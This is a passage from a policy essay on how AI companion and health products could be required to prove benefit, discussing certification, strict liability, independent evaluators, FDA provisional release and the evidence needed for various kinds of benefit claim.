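Papakonstantinou and colleagues found that none of ten leading governance instruments requires evidence of benefit, and they propose a certificate that would. Independent bodies would examine the product as people use it. A basic certificate would rest on evidence that responsible companies already have, while higher grades would require stronger evidence that users are better off. The scheme would be voluntary, but large customers could insist on it, as many already do with outside audits of data security.

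They argue that buyers currently can't tell a careful company from one that uses the same marketing language. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital investors agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

One objection is that companies lack the necessary measurements. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that frontier labs already produce plenty of evidence, such as safety tests and incident records. But almost all of that evidence concerns harm. Evidence of benefit would have to come from new studies, so the objection is stronger than they allow. A certificate also needs a minimum safety standard that applies no matter how large the benefit, and their proposal includes one. Without it, a bot with a poor suicide safeguard could still be certified because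 it scored well on comforting people.

### Checking how a company works

Other proposals focus on how a company builds and runs its product. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers often confuse safety with a system doing what they intended. In safety engineering, a system can fully meet its specification and still hurt people, so the good intentions in a company's mission statement don't reduce the need for a risk assessment.

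Khlaaf recommends defining the conditions in which a system should work before assessing its risks. The maker of a self-driving car might specify dry motorways in daylight. A companion-bot company might specify conversations in English with adults who aren't in crisis, and would then have to show how the bot recognises users outside those limits. Such limits are much harder to write for a general-purpose model, which is partly why nobody can assess all its risks at once.

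Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, turned similar ideas into interviews, a scoring guide and a standard report. They tried these methods on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but they don't show that a company with good procedures will cause less harm, and neither tool resembles a companion bot.

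### Making companies pay for any harm

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm has to pay for it, even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for any injuries the animal causes. Unlike under the risk-utility test for product designs, a company couldn't avoid paying by proving that its design was reasonable.

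The attraction is that courts wouldn't have to judge the benefit claim. If a flaw causes $10 million of harm a year and a repair would cost $2 million, the company has a reason to make the repair whether or not a jury understands the software. If no repair exists and customers value the product enough, the company can pay the victims and keep selling it.

But families would still have to prove causation, and a company that can't pay has little to fear from a larger judgment. Character.AI, for example, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Compulsory insurance would help, and it would give insurers a reason to demand good data about harm.

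Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The worry about open source is understandable, because someone who gives a model away can't control how it's used or charge enough to cover the claims.

Making a company pay for all the harm its product causes could also force a useful product off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove some American vaccine makers out of the business. In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme for people injured by vaccines, which is now funded by a small tax on each dose. A similar fund could make sense for an AI product with a proven public benefit, but not for one whose benefit nobody has tested.

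### Making the judge independent

Whoever checks a company's benefit claim needs protection from pressure by that company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how to provide this protection, involving 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher.

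For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Well-being is harder to measure than pollution, but an AI company that picks and pays its evaluator puts that evaluator under much the same pressure as an auditor picked and paid by a plant.

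A "third-party" evaluator isn't necessarily independent. Kim and colleagues use the term for anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which could include another department of the same company. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want an institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. That may be hard to achieve, since many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. A workable minimum is that the company can't choose the evaluator alone, end the contract because it dislikes the findings, or block their publication except to protect sensitive details.

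The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run parts of its tests or maintain the data sets, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This would also make it harder for companies to train their models to the test, provided the questions stayed secret.

### The cost of delay

The main objection to strict standards is that people suffer while they wait for a product that works. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, but it is right that delay can kill, and deaths caused by delay are even harder to see than those a bot prevents.

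Drug regulation provides the best evidence. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new medicines worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. From 1992, fees from drug companies paid for more FDA reviewers, which sped up decisions. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in those years and later withdrew as unsafe.

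These findings are serious, and anyone who wants strict rules for AI should accept that such rules could lead to deaths. But the faster decisions came mainly from hiring more reviewers, not from asking for less proof. For AI, this may mean governments should pay for enough people competent to judge the evidence.

A drop in the number of new drugs is also a loss only if the missing drugs would have worked. After 1962 the FDA reviewed medicines it had allowed onto the market without proof that they worked. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, almost a third, not effective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, presumably in good faith.

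Waiting for evidence should also take less time for a chatbot than for a drug. The company can give different versions to randomly chosen users overnight, and Kirk and colleagues tested companion-style bots on more than 2,000 people in four weeks. Finding out whether a bot relieves loneliness is worth a few months' delay. Delay does more harm when an app serves people who have no doctor, which is a good reason to test that app among them first, with close supervision.

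Strict rules can also push companies toward making less regulated products. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, worried that developers would limit useful medical software to avoid costly device rules, according to the National Law Review. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Clearer rules and simpler studies for low-risk products would reduce this problem, as would applying some duties to every product that people use for their health, whatever its label.

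### Provisional release, and the problem of late trials

A regulator can also let people use a promising product while its maker finishes the research. The FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. A drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it has an effect, such as shrinking a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

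An early sign of benefit can mislead. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. In a trial of two of these drugs, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Feeling better straight after a chat is a similar early sign, which may or may not predict less loneliness a month later.

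Confirmatory trials often run late. The US health department's inspector general (2022), in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, found 104 approvals with unfinished trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had missed its original completion date, by nearly 12 years in the worst case. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approved uses for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of them.

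Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A trial of about 1,700 women found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made withdrawal quicker.

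An invented example shows why the deadline matters so much. An AI health app is equally likely to save 40 lives a year or cause 20 deaths a year, and a study can show which it does. The table gives the expected result over five years.

| Policy | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Release the app and never test it | 50 |
| Test it for a year, then release it only if it works | 80 |
| Release it during a one-year study and withdraw it if it fails | 90 |
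| Release it during a study that takes four years | 60 |

Provisional release is the best policy if the study is prompt and the app is certain to be withdrawn if it fails. If the study takes more than two years, testing the app for a year before release would have been better. Companies have little reason to hurry, because they earn money until the study is finished and may then lose the product.

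The FDA is already trying provisional release for digital health. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer patients in a Medicare programme devices that the agency has not yet authorised. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* says that the pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk, and that the agency expects companies to seek authorisation later with the data they collect. The agency looks for a reasonable expectation of benefit, a plan for analysing the results and a timetable. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says that the agency had not evaluated whether the selected devices worked for the purposes under study.

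The FDA pilot's first participant, in July 2026, was a glucose-monitoring programme. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that two of the first four use generative AI and that the FDA plans to select up to 40. One of the two, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, using an AI voice. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, according to *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* (Fierce Healthcare).

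This is a reasonable experiment, with limited numbers and medical supervision. But the FDA doesn't list a comparison group among the things it asks for, so the data may not show what the AI added. The agency may also waive its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review, which seems hard to justify when patients are helping to find out whether a product works. A better version would tell patients they are helping to test the product, compare them with similar patients receiving ordinary care, and end the permission automatically on a fixed date unless the company had delivered its results.

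### The least evidence for five kinds of claim

The table below combines the standards and proposals above, and no authority applies it in this form. Every row assumes the company has already measured the flaw and tried to fix it. A claim that meets the minimum can still fail if the harm is large.

| Benefit claim | Least evidence | Who should judge it | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People feel better after using it" | A randomised comparison of the current product with an ordinary alternative, such as talking to someone or watching a video | The company, if it publishes its plan in advance and lets outsiders check the data | After a major change to the model, or credible reports of serious harm |
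| "It makes people less lonely" or "It improves well-being" | A randomised trial lasting months, with measurements well after the last conversation, and a year's follow-up of users and similar non-users | Researchers whom the company can't overrule | Every year, and after a major change |
| "It treats an illness" or "It prevents suicide" | A randomised trial against good existing care, supervised by clinicians, with continued monitoring for rare harms | A health regulator | On a fixed date, with automatic withdrawal if the results are missing |
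| "It serves people who have nothing else" | Data on what users would otherwise have done, and a comparison with that alternative | The public body or funder, with independent advice | When a service opens or closes, or users change |
| "Society needs this frontier model" | A range for the total risk, results that existing models couldn't have achieved, and dated forecasts of future benefits | A public authority, using evaluators whose findings the lab can't veto | Before each much more capable model, and after a serious incident or failed forecast |
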